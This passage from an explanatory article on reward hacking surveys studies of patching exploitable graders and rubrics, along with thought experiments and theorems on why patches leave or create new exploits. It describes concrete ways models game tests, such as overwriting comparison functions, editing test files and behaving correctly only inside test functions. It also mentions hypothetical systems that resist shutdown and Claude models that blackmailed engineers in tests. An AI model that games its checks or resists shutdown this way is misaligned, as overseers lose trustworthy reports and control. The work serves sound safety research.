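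Training on the imperfect rubrics nevertheless helped. Dai and colleagues tested a model with 9 billion parameters on 525 medical tasks that were not used in training and had rubrics written by physicians. A model trained on tasks from a fixed set of instructions scored 0.424. Letting the system revise those instructions raised the score to 0.506. Adding the adversary raised it by another 0.027, to 0.533, and the gain was larger on the difficult tasks, from 0.370 to 0.427. Each score comes from the end of one training run, so chance may explain part of a difference this small.

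The exploit count includes false alarms. Dai and colleagues had a language model review 12,147 suspected exploits from their training runs. In 17 percent, the supposedly better answer was no better than the suspected exploit, so the rubric was not at fault. In one tax case, the system preferred an answer that used a wrong threshold from a web page over one that computed the figures correctly. A loop that patches every suspected exploit will therefore sometimes damage a sound reward.

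### Whether the patch itself is correct

For programming tasks, a researcher can run the patched grader on a solution known to be correct. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software. Each task comes with tests and the fix the developers adopted. A wrong fix counts as an exploit if it passes the tests but behaves differently from the developers' fix. One exploit checked whether it was running inside either of two particular test functions and behaved correctly only there.

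Rajan selected 11 tasks for repair, 8 with a confirmed exploit, and had a language model write additional tests to reject the exploits. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result on the developers' fix, 65 (61.9 percent) rejected it. The causes Rajan examined were ordinary programming mistakes, such as a wrong import or a check for the opposite of the documented behaviour. In training, a test like this would withhold the reward from a correct solution.

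A new test must also reject the exploit, and repair systems often ask a language model to judge whether it does. In a run without the check against the developers' fix, the judge reported that 7 of the 8 hackable tasks had been repaired. When Rajan ran the tests, only 1 had been. Software errors caused three of the four repair runs to aim mostly at the wrong exploits, but this run was not one of them. Eight tasks and a single model family are too few to estimate a general failure rate, but the result shows that a judge's verdict can differ widely from the result of running the code.

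The same approach did much better when Rajan counted only repairs that had passed both checks. In 5,016 attempts used to train an open coding model, the audit found 324 wrong fixes that the original tests had accepted. For 290 of them, a model wrote a test that accepts the correct fix and rejects the wrong one. This result is compatible with the earlier one, which counts every test the model wrote, because it counts wrong fixes for which at least one test worked. But each of the 290 repairs blocks one known wrong fix, and a different one might still pass.

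Repeated repair can also make a grader too strict. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had one model attack a grader and another repair it, round after round. For tasks from KernelBench, which asks for fast programs for graphics processors, they saved time by checking each patch against a single correct program. The patches eventually blocked a standard function for loading custom code. The check missed this because the correct program did not use that function, and the final grader rejected every honest program that stronger models submitted. After a model relaxed two of the defences, the pass rate for honest programs from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro returned to 98 percent, and the attacks in the evaluation still failed.

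After five rounds, the strict grader stopped all 49 of Gemini's unaided attacks, but it also rejected every honest program. With the two defences relaxed, 61 percent of those attacks succeeded. A low rate of successful attacks therefore can't be interpreted without the pass rate for honest programs.

### How often a fresh attack succeeds

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) developed this method further in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They used 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, in which a model operates a computer by typing commands. First they moved the grader to a separate environment and copied over only the files the model was supposed to produce, so the model could no longer tamper with the grader directly. Then copies of GPT-5.6-Luna, one of OpenAI's weaker models, attacked and repaired the grader for up to 15 rounds. The attacking copy could read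 the grader's code, to make up for its lower ability.

The system accepted a patch only after three checks. A reviewer looked for changes to the task's meaning, the grader had to accept a stored collection of correct solutions, and a model had to solve the task again from scratch. The team then told a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, to pass the tasks without solving them:

| Stage of repair | Attacks that succeed | Attacks that succeed with access to the grader's code | Honest attempts that pass |
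|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate grader | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Moving the grader, before any exploits were patched individually, accounted for about two thirds of the fall in the success rate from 69.9 to 12.1 percent. The first two rounds of patching accounted for most of the rest. The last ten rounds lowered the rate by only one percentage point for an attacker that could not read the grader's code, but by almost ten points for one that could. Opus 5 with that access still succeeded in 63.1 percent of its attempts.

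It is hard to know which column is the better guide to reinforcement learning. A model in training does not normally read the grader, but it can learn what the grader accepts from its scores on thousands of attempts. Zeng and colleagues leave the effect on training to future work.

Their checks on patches kept the drop in the honest pass rate to about two percentage points. Without any checks, only 71.2 percent of honest attempts passed at the end. Zhong and colleagues had used only one check on their own Terminal Bench tasks, which was to have an honest model make a fresh attempt. Their loop cut the success rate of attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro from 39 to 17 percent, but the honest pass rate fell from 76.1 to 65.2 percent.

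Repairing the graders repeatedly also worked better than repairing them once. For comparison, Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on each separated grader and then repaired it once, with the same checks. Opus 5 succeeded in 24.5 percent of attacks on these graders, twice the rate after repeated repair.

One task, a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, shows where the difference came from. The attacker first disabled a function that the tests used to compare numbers. The repair model wrote its own comparison function, the attacker overwrote it, and the repair model then moved the comparison into the body of the tests. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early, and each led to another repair. The grader that was repaired only once still had the original comparison function. Opus 5, with access to the code, beat that grader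 in all three attempts and the repeatedly repaired one in none.

All these rates also depend on the attacker. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, Rajan found exploits in 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, or 22.4 percent. On the same tests, the newer Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8 percent over three runs. Both attackers saw the first 30 lines of the developers' fix, which a model in training would not. Without those lines, the rate for Sonnet 5.5 fell to 32.0 percent. With them, its rate was 21.8 percent when Rajan counted only wrong fixes that failed on a case described in the bug report.

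Extensive human repair also leaves exploits behind. The maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineering hours on a new version and repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked a sample of 100 tasks from that version with Sonnet 5.5 and confirmed exploits in 23.

### Exploits found and damage done

Counting exploits gives each one the same weight, but the damage from an exploit depends on the true reward lost per use, multiplied by how often the policy uses it. A single exploit can ruin a training run, as when rejected tool calls spread to all 256 office attempts in *Maco-RL*. Exploits that a trained policy never uses do no damage, even if there are fifty of them.

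The KernelBench experiment shows that attacks can stop succeeding while a grader still has exploits. From the eighth round on, none of Gemini 3.1 Pro's test attacks succeeded, either in its 49 unaided attempts or in the 133 that followed published exploits. But the attacker inside the loop was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds. One slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up the attacker's own, and the grader reported a speedup of 93,862 times. None of the 49 unaided attempts had used this trick. A count of exploits would include it, although a model without access to the grader's code might rarely discover it.

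Zhong and colleagues collected the attacks once and scored the same programs against each version of the grader. The absence of successful test attacks therefore shows only that the old attacks stopped working. A strong model that adapted to the patched grader might have done better.

Liu and colleagues had a language model rate the severity of the loopholes from 1 to 4. The loopholes from the real regulations averaged 1.9. They present their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as an estimate of economic harm.

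Rajan comes closer to measuring damage by examining rewarded work from models that were not told to cheat. A model reviewer judged 60 of 873 rewarded attempts (6.9 percent) from the open coding model's training data to be wrong fixes. In DeepSWE, a newer programming benchmark, a deliberate attack succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks, but only 12 of 1,344 passing submissions from five leading models were confirmed as wrong. The count of 12 depends on a strict standard of proof. It also leaves out tasks that Rajan had already repaired, probably including those nine, so it does not show how often models exploit the tasks known to be hackable. TestJack, a separate audit of the same benchmark that used different models and a different rule, rejected 43.5 percent of the passing attempts it examined.

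Neither audit directly tested whether the patches reduced the damage, which would require training models on both the original and the repaired graders. Dai and colleagues trained with and without their adversary and scored the results by a standard from outside the loop. Their model improved even though the adversary could still beat most of the repaired rubrics.

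## Why does a patch often leave or create another exploit?

Penalising one exploit can lead to another through substitution, in which training shifts to the policy with the next-highest proxy return. The patch itself can also reward the wrong behaviour, as Peter Krcah's new measure of jumping did.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

In the Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why a patched system may substitute another exploit. Suppose a system ranks X above all its other options, and its designers add a penalty that covers X. The new top option is then likely to be the one most similar to X that the penalty does not cover.

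Yudkowsky's example is a system built to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. When the programmers give it more computing power, its range of options grows and it starts planning to give people heroin. They notice in time and attach a penalty of 100 to that, so the system turns to cocaine. They penalise the other prohibited drugs, and it starts researching a new one. They penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and it plans a separate machine to do so. When they extend the penalty to machines, it plans to pay humans instead. When they penalise all involuntary drugging, it designs an advertising campaign for heroin. They penalise that too, and the system goes back to taking out the garbage. Later it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it finds another option: altering people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

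The last penalty seemed to work because the system had not yet found a better option that the penalties didn't cover. Each patch leaves the system with fewer ways to earn high reward, but it gains new ones whenever it becomes more capable.

Yudkowsky expects this pattern only when a system searches for whatever meets a criterion, because a close variant of a patched exploit can then meet the criterion for the same reason the original did. Reinforcement learning searches this way. It also tends to find close variants first, because training changes a policy in small steps, starting from one that already uses the exploit.

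There must also be too many options for the designers to list everything close to X. In tic-tac-toe, a designer who wants to keep a program out of the centre can check the other eight squares and confirm that none works in almost the same way. Nobody can check every chemical, or every way of getting a chemical into a person. Real training setups fall in between. Xiaomi's team, for example, closed numerous but apparently not endless routes to published bug fixes.

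Finally, the system must lack an exact definition of what the designers value. Chess has far too many positions to list, but a program can recognise checkmate exactly, so its designers don't need endless patches about which positions are good. Designers who use a proxy nearly always lack such a definition, since an exact and usable one would let them train on the true reward.

In the comments on the article, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepted most of the argument but took it as a reason not to build systems that maximise an explicitly defined goal at all. He thought people were unlikely to build one that maximises X minus an improvised penalty, because that "looks totally doomed". Yudkowsky replied that the alternatives, such as systems that choose actions people would approve of, would probably involve the same kind of search. Christiano's forecast was too hopeful, at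 least for narrow tasks, because Baronio and colleagues used this kind of improvised penalty when they gave zero reward to programs using PyTorch's functional operators.

### Patch resistance

Arbital's *Patch resistance* covers a wider class of problems, which most simple fixes would only move elsewhere. Some arise because certain things, such as staying switched on, usually help a system achieve almost any goal. Penalising one method of staying on doesn't remove the advantage of staying on. If designers penalise the system for deleting its shutdown code, it can write new code that restarts it after a shutdown. If they penalise it for running after a shutdown, it can build a second system to carry on its work.

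Other problems resist patching because what the designers want is complicated, and an outcome they don't want scores highest under a simple description of it. A system that maximises smiles might fix people's lips in a smile with metal pins. If the designers redefine the goal as pleasure, the system proposes heroin. If they exclude drugs, it proposes a genetic change with the same effect. If they insist on events that naturally make people happy, it proposes a simulated world.

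The problem may still have a solution. Arbital gives an example from the history of AI. A ringing burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless there has just been an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. Researchers who wrote such knowledge as rules in formal logic needed more and more special cases. Causal models, which represent both causes and how they affect the alarm, made the special cases unnecessary. Charles Ofria's last repair to Avida, which tracked lines of descent, was a small change of this kind.

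### Three penalties in a row

The happiness and shutdown stories are thought experiments about very capable systems, but substitution needs nothing so advanced. Suppose training can find only four policies. The honest one has a proxy return of 10 and a true return of 10. Exploits A, B and C have proxy returns of 15, 14 and 12, and true returns near 0. The designer trains, looks at the winner, deducts 10 from its proxy return and trains again:

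| Penalised so far | Honest | A | B | C | Policy that training finds | Its true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 15 | 14 | 12 | A | near 0 |
| A | 10 | 5 | 14 | 12 | B | near 0 |
| A and B | 10 | 5 | 4 | 12 | C | near 0 |
| A, B and C | 10 | 5 | 4 | 2 | Honest | 10 |

All three patches permanently stop the exploits they penalise, but only the third increases true return. A designer who gave up after two rounds would conclude that patching is useless. The winner's proxy return falls from 15 to 14 to 12, which is a sign of progress, but a falling score during training looks more like failure.

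Each penalty must also exceed the exploit's lead over the honest policy, which is 5 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. If the designer deducts only 2 from A, leaving 13, and then 3 from B, leaving 11, training goes back to A.

Patching works in the example partly because the list of exploits is short. With 500 exploits between 10 and 15, the same procedure would take 500 rounds, unless some penalties covered many exploits at once. The rubrics of Dai and colleagues suggest that the list can be long. About a third of the exploits in their runs contained wrong or unsafe statements that no criterion penalised, and penalising one false statement leaves all the others unpenalised. Another third depended on a loose reading of some criterion. Narrow patches make the list even longer. In the simulations of Liu and colleagues, loopholes returned with new wording but the same mechanism.

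A stronger model may also find exploits that were not on the designer's original list. According to Arbital, a design patched until it works at one level of ability will probably break at a much higher level. The newer attacker was more successful in Rajan's audits, which gives this prediction some support.

### When the designer misses an exploit

The designer in the table also recognises every exploit. If B looked like honest work, the designer would be satisfied when training found it after the penalty on A, and the true return would stay near 0. The patch would have replaced a known exploit with one that nobody is looking for. Penalising the visible signs of an exploit can also teach a system to hide them, because an undetected exploit keeps its full reward.

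In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment in which reward hacking can be detected exactly. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It can edit both the solution file and the test file, so it can earn the proxy reward by making the test accept anything. The researchers can find every such case by checking the arithmetic themselves.

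The researchers trained the models with the test result as the only reward. Only two of the eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then gave the others about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model and repeated the training. They had kept only examples that passed the test, as developers commonly do, but about 1.2 percent of these had passed by cheating. One model with 7 billion parameters went on to cheat in 96 percent of its attempts. A flat penalty on each detected hack let the true reward recover, but this required knowing which attempts were hacks, and few designers can check that so easily.

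A system that searches for exploits during training is more practical for designers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes one that adds penalties to a reward model and updates them while the policy trains. On clinical counselling and creative writing, the penalties allowed training to run longer and produce better responses than the reward model alone. Without them, patterns that earned high reward spread to most responses, and even to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model did not score. So patching one behaviour at a time can sometimes keep up as one exploit replaces another, at least on a single task with similar training examples. But the system can penalise a pattern only after it starts to appear in the policy's responses.

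### When a penalty falls on honest work

The penalties in the table don't lower the honest policy's score, but suppose each one also took 3 points from it. After three patches, the honest policy would score 1, while A would score 5, B 4 and C 2. Training would return to A, the first exploit the designer patched. Exploits that initially scored too low to matter, such as 8 or 9, would also become attractive. This worry is realistic because most of the new tests in Rajan's repair experiment rejected the developers' own fix.

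A designer can also reward what the exploits lack. If a new criterion gives 6 points to the honest policy and none to the exploits, the honest policy rises to 16 and beats all three at once. Dai and colleagues rely mostly on repairs of this sort. In one run, 1,175 of the 1,451 criteria their system accepted added points for something the exploit had left out. The adversary could then change its exploits to meet the new criteria, which helps explain why it kept winning. After the repairs made before training, the honest answer led by the required 0.20 on only 22 percent of the repaired tasks. Still, an answer that has to state a specific medical fact to score well is more useful than one that only names the topic.

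### Learning the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong's reply to Yudkowsky, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, proposes treating patches as examples to generalise from. A cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its designers forbid breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue vase and later a red one, and the designers add each colour to the ban. It would be better if the robot inferred from the first few patches that it should not break vases. Some generalisation is unavoidable anyway, since even the ban on breaking white vases has to hold in every room and every light.

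In the table, if the system correctly extended a penalty on A to B and C, one round of patching would be enough. Armstrong hopes for much broader generalization, where a system given patches against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people could infer that it should not imprison small children. Armstrong leaves open whether this is possible and whether the system might learn to manipulate people instead.

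One commenter on the article noted that neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their examples, and "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases." Another answered that the wrong rule is sometimes the simpler one. If people give rewards by pressing a button, the rule that reward comes from the button fits every example and is simpler than any account of what the people want. Lists of patches have the same weakness, because the rule "avoid whatever the designers notice" fits every patch.

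Experiments support the modest version of Armstrong's idea better than the ambitious one. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a detector on one kind of exploit and tested it on others. The detector's score was the chance that it would rate an exploit as more suspicious than an honest answer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.75 to 0.77 when trained on either flattering the user or padding answers and tested on the other, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when the transfer was between one of these and gaming programming tasks. The exploits themselves generalized more easily than the detector did. Training a model to game programming tasks raised its rate of flattery from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, although nothing in that training rewarded flattery. A detector trained only on gamed programming tasks would therefore miss many cases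 of flattery.

The system with evolving penalties is a more direct test, because its developers also retrained the reward model on the behaviours they had discovered. This did not prevent reward hacking. The retraining had not damaged the model, since its accuracy on its general test was about the same afterwards (78.61 percent) as before (78.48 percent).

What the examples teach may matter more than their number. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied Anthropic's older Claude models, which sometimes misbehaved in tests built on fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a situation quite different from the test, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero.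 This work did not repair a reward function, so it is only indirect evidence about Armstrong's proposal, but it suggests that teaching a model why acts are forbidden generalises better than teaching it a list of forbidden acts.

A rule learned from patches is another proxy for the true reward, and so is the correction that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learn from people's comparisons. Training can exploit errors in either, just as it can exploit errors in a hand-written penalty.

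### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, give an early example of a correction that created an exploit. They wanted a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. To guide learning, they added a reward for riding towards the goal, with no penalty for riding away. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes the result, which was that the bicycle rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

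Suppose the reward is 1 point for each metre the bicycle gets closer to the goal. If the bicycle rides in a circle of radius r with the goal outside it, its distance to the goal varies by 2r, so it gains 2r points on the half of each lap that approaches the goal and loses none on the other half. That is 40 points per lap at a radius of 20 metres and 100 at a radius of 50. If the goal is a kilometre away, riding straight there earns 1,000 points once. Without discounting, ten laps of the larger circle earn the same, and eleven earn more.

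Circling earns less reward per metre than riding to the goal, since a lap of 314 metres earns only 100 points. It still earns more in total because it can continue indefinitely, while reaching the goal ends the reward. The extra reward was meant to help learning, not to remove an exploit, but it has the same form as a patch, and it rewarded circling, which had earned nothing before.

### Potential-based shaping

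Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe from this fault. They give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following term to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding such a term to any reward function leaves the best policies unchanged in any environment. No other added term has this guarantee unless the designer knows more about the environment.

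For the bicycle, the potential could be the distance to the goal with a minus sign. Without discounting, the bicycle then earns 1 point for each metre closer and loses 1 for each metre farther away, so a lap of the larger circle pays 100 − 100 = 0. The same happens on any closed loop. If the program goes from state 1 to state 2, then to state 3 and back to state 1, it earns

[Φ(2) − Φ(1)] + [Φ(3) − Φ(2)] + [Φ(1) − Φ(3)] = 0

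because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

With discounting, a single loop can leave a remainder, but the cancellation still works over the whole run. The step at time t adds γ^(t+1) times the potential of the next state, and the following step subtracts the same amount. Only −Φ(starting state) is left, which no policy can affect. If runs end after a fixed number of steps, the potential of the last state is left over too, and a policy could gain reward by finishing in a state with high potential. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) therefore sets the potential of final states to zero.

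The two-state example shows the effect on whole policies. Suppose state 0 has a potential of 0 and state 1 has a potential of 4, with γ = 0.5 as before. Moving from state 0 to state 1 then earns an extra 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2, and moving back earns 0 − 4 = −4. Staying in state 0 adds nothing, and staying in state 1 adds 2 − 4 = −2. The policy that always switches has a visit count of 1 for each move, so its return changes by 2 − 4 = −2. "Always action 1" has a visit count of 0.5 for moving from state 0 to state 1 and 1.5 for staying in state 1, so its return changes by 1 − 3 = −2. The other two policies also change by −2. The four returns fall from 5, 3, 1 and 1 to 3, 1, −1 and −1, so the ranking stays the same.

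*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof that if an added reward term preserves the best policies for every reward function, it cannot change the order of any two policies. The term must preserve the best policies even when the original reward is zero everywhere. All policies tie for best under that reward, so they must also tie under the added term alone. This means every policy earns the same amount from the term, and adding it to any other reward shifts every policy's total equally.

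A correction of this form therefore cannot remove an exploit. In the boat race, a potential that rises with progress around the course would add the same total to the circling boat's score and the finishing boat's, so circling would still score higher. The term can still help with learning. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, it has the same effect as starting the program with different estimates of how good each action is. That could help with the Lego-stacking arm of Popov and colleagues, where the problem was finding the best policy rather than how the reward ranked policies.

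According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two reward functions rank all policies the same way only if they differ by some combination of potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and shifts of reward between an action's possible results that keep its average the same. Any change that removes an exploit must go beyond these, so it reorders at least some policies. In the earlier two-state example, the penalty of 3 aimed at constant switching also broke a tie by putting "always action 0" below "always stay". Whether that was an improvement depends on the true reward.

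## Can any proxy be safe to optimise over all policies?

A designer who patches exploits one by one hopes to end up with a proxy that has none. In the strictest sense, this means that no change of policy can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Skalse and colleagues showed that if training can reach every policy, such a proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

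### Hackable pairs

Skalse and colleagues call the true reward and the proxy a hackable pair if there are two policies, A and B, such that

true return of A < true return of B, and proxy return of A > proxy return of B

A proxy and a true reward are an unhackable pair if there are no two policies A and B for which moving from B to A raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Ties in the proxy don't violate this definition. If A and B have the same proxy return but B has a higher true return, the proxy fails to distinguish the two policies but doesn't reverse their order.

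The definition depends on the environment and the set of policies, but not on the training algorithm. Skalse and colleagues left the algorithm out because researchers don't understand well how policies change during training. Training often stops short of the best policy, and it can jump suddenly to a new kind of behaviour. An unhackable proxy would be safe in either case.

Even if a proxy is hackable, training may never move from B to A. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows when it does for a simplified kind of training, in which the policy improves in tiny steps and an automatic checker accepts all correct answers but also some wrong ones. Such training moves from B to A if and only if, at some moment, the growing share of wrong answers among the accepted ones reduces the number of correct answers by more than the rising acceptance rate increases it.

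### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. Each room has a value, and the return is the sum of the values of the rooms the robot cleans. The designer tries to simplify the true values, either by leaving rooms out or by ignoring differences between them:

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | Example of a reversal |
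|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone against bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom against kitchen alone |

In the second row, the attic alone has a higher proxy return than the bedroom and kitchen together (1 against 0) but a lower true return (1 against 2). In the last row, the attic and bedroom together have a higher proxy return than the kitchen (2 against 1) but a lower true return (2.5 against 3).

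Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a designer can leave out details if together they matter less than any single detail that remains, but the rule can fail. Suppose the attic is worth 2, the bedroom 3 and the kitchen 1.5, and the proxy leaves out only the kitchen. This satisfies the rule because the kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms. Yet the proxy ranks the bedroom above the attic and kitchen together, even though those two are worth 3.5. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule that always works, so the designer has to check that the proxy never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order to their true values.

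The two safe proxies in these examples are safe only because the robot never acts at random. In the first row, if the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and cleans nothing else, its proxy and true returns are both 0.5. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1, so the coin-tossing robot has the higher proxy return but the lower true return. The proxy in the third row fails in the same way. Always cleaning only the attic gives proxy and true returns of 1, while cleaning the kitchen with probability 0.9, and nothing else, gives a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.8.

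### The theorem

The main result of Skalse and colleagues, their Theorem 1, covers every set of policies that contains an open set. An open set is one in which every policy can change all its action probabilities slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set. The policies that take every action with some positive probability form an open set, so the set of all policies contains one. The theorem then reads:

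If a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on that set are equivalent on it.

A trivial reward gives every policy in the set the same return, and equivalent rewards rank all the policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case, in which one reward is constant. The theorem also allows equivalent rewards, and so does *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary by one of the paper's authors. The theorem's only assumptions about the environment are that it has finitely many states and actions, that there are at least two actions, and that the program can reach every state.

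No such theorem holds for functions in general. The summary compares tanh, which rises everywhere, with ReLU, which is 0 for all negative inputs and rises for positive ones. ReLU loses the distinctions between negative inputs but never reverses any, so it would be a safe simplification of tanh. Returns can't behave like this because they are linear in the visit counts. A linear function that is flat in one region is flat everywhere, so a proxy can't ignore differences among one group of policies and still track differences among the rest.

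Skalse and colleagues conclude that a designer cannot reward a system only for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, and rely on this never conflicting with anything else people value. If the dishwashing reward is a proxy for everything people value, and it does not rank all policies in the same way, the two form a hackable pair. The theorem still applies after any number of patches, because each patched reward is a new proxy, which is hackable unless the patch made it trivial or equivalent to the true reward.

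### The proof by mixing

The proof is simpler if policies can be non-stationary, meaning their actions can depend on earlier events as well as on the current state. Suppose the true reward and the proxy form an unhackable pair and neither is trivial.

1. Some policy is best under both rewards. To find it, take the policies with the highest true return, and among those pick one with the highest proxy return. If any other policy had a higher proxy return, it would have a lower true return, and the two rewards would be hackable. The same reasoning gives a policy that is worst under both.
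2. The program can mix these two policies. At the start, it chooses the best policy with probability λ and the worst with probability 1 − λ, and then keeps to its choice. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise in a straight line from their lowest value to their highest.
3. Now take any other policy. Some mixture, with λ = α, has the same true return as this policy. Some mixture, with λ = β, has the same proxy return.
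4. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them forms a reversed pair with the policy. Suppose true returns run from 0 to 10 and proxy returns from 0 to 100, and the policy has a true return of 6 and a proxy return of 70. Then α is 0.6 and β is 0.7. The mixture with λ = 0.65 has a true return of 6.5, which is higher than the policy's, and a proxy return of 65, which is lower.
5. The rewards are unhackable, so α and β must be equal for every policy. Each policy is therefore equally far up the scale from worst to best under both rewards, and the two rankings are the same.

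The argument shows that an unhackable, non-trivial proxy return must be a straight-line function of the true return with a positive slope, which is slightly more than the theorem requires.

Stationary policies need a different proof because their action probabilities depend only on the current state, not on an initial choice. Tossing a coin at every step gives different visit counts from tossing it once at the start, as in the two-state example.

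### The geometric argument

For stationary policies, the proof treats each policy's visit counts as a point in space. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes these points as forming a convex solid with flat sides, whose corners all correspond to deterministic policies. The solid's dimension is the number of states multiplied by one less than the number of actions.

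The two-state example, in which constant switching had the highest return, has dimension 2 × (2 − 1) = 2, so its policies fit on a flat drawing. Let u be the visit count of action 1 in state 0, and v the visit count of action 0 in state 1. These two numbers determine the other two counts. The four deterministic policies lie at the corners of a quadrilateral:

| Policy | u | v | Return | Return with a penalty of 3 on action 0 in state 1 |
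|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always switch | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Always action 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Always stay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

In these coordinates the original return is 1 + 4u, and the penalty changes it to 1 + 4u − 3v. Policies with equal returns lie along straight contour lines. The original contours are vertical because the return depends only on u, and the penalty tilts them. From any policy inside the quadrilateral, a small move that adds 0.02 to u and 0.03 to v raises the original return by 0.08 and lowers the penalised return by 0.01, so the two policies form a reversed pair. The move is possible because the starting policy is not on the edge.

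The first of the general proof's three steps shows that an open set of policies contains a small ball of visit counts, so the program can move a short distance from the centre in every direction. This holds because a policy's visit counts determine its action probabilities. The probability of an action in a state is the visit count for that action divided by the total for the state. That total is never zero, because a policy that takes every action with positive probability visits every state.

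The second step is to compare the contours of the two returns through the centre of the ball. If the contours cross, they cut the ball into four wedges, and in one of them the true return is higher than at the centre and the proxy return is lower. If the contours coincide but the returns rise on opposite sides, any move off the contour raises one return and lowers the other. For an unhackable pair of rewards, the two returns must therefore share a contour and rise on the same side of it.

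The last step extends this from the ball to all policies. The contours of a linear function are parallel everywhere, so two rewards with the same contours in a small ball have the same contours throughout. If two distant policies have equal true returns, the difference between their visit counts can be scaled down to fit inside the ball. The scaled difference lies along the shared contour, so the policies also have equal proxy returns.

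### Three actions and one patch

A smaller example shows what a patch can and can't do. A program gives one answer, which can be bad, fair or good, and then the problem ends. The true rewards for these answers are 0, 1 and 2, respectively. The proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3, so the proxy overrates good answers. A designer patches the proxy by lowering the 3 to 2.2.

| Probabilities of bad, fair, good | True return | Proxy return | Patched proxy return |
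|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.08 |
| 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.14 |
| 0.18, 0.62, 0.2 | 1.02 | 1.22 | 1.06 |

Switching from the top-row policy to the middle-row policy raises the true return from 1.0 to 1.1 but lowers the proxy return from 1.4 to 1.3. The patch corrects this reversal, because the patched return rises from 1.08 to 1.14. But switching from the top-row policy to the bottom-row policy still produces a reversal, since the true return rises from 1.00 to 1.02 while the patched return falls from 1.08 to 1.06.

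More generally, suppose a change of policy moves probability from good and bad answers to fair ones. With the original proxy, the change is a reversal if fair answers gain between 2 and 3 times the probability that good answers lose. With the patched proxy, the range is between 2 and 2.2 times. The range disappears only if the proxy's reward for a good answer is exactly 2.

The patch also makes the worst reversal much smaller. Without the patch, always giving a fair answer has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 1. Giving a good answer a third of the time and a bad one otherwise has the same proxy return but a true return of 2/3. Slightly raising the chance of a good answer makes the proxy rank the second policy above the first, so a reversal can lower the true return by almost 1/3. With the patch, a reversal can lower it by at most 1/11. Hackability is a yes-or-no property, so it does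 not reflect this improvement.

A good answer is the best action under the true reward, the original proxy and the patched one. Fully optimising any of them would therefore produce a program that always gives good answers, with the highest possible true return. The reversals concern only policies along the way to that result. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because some reversals are unlikely to matter in training.

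### Near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies

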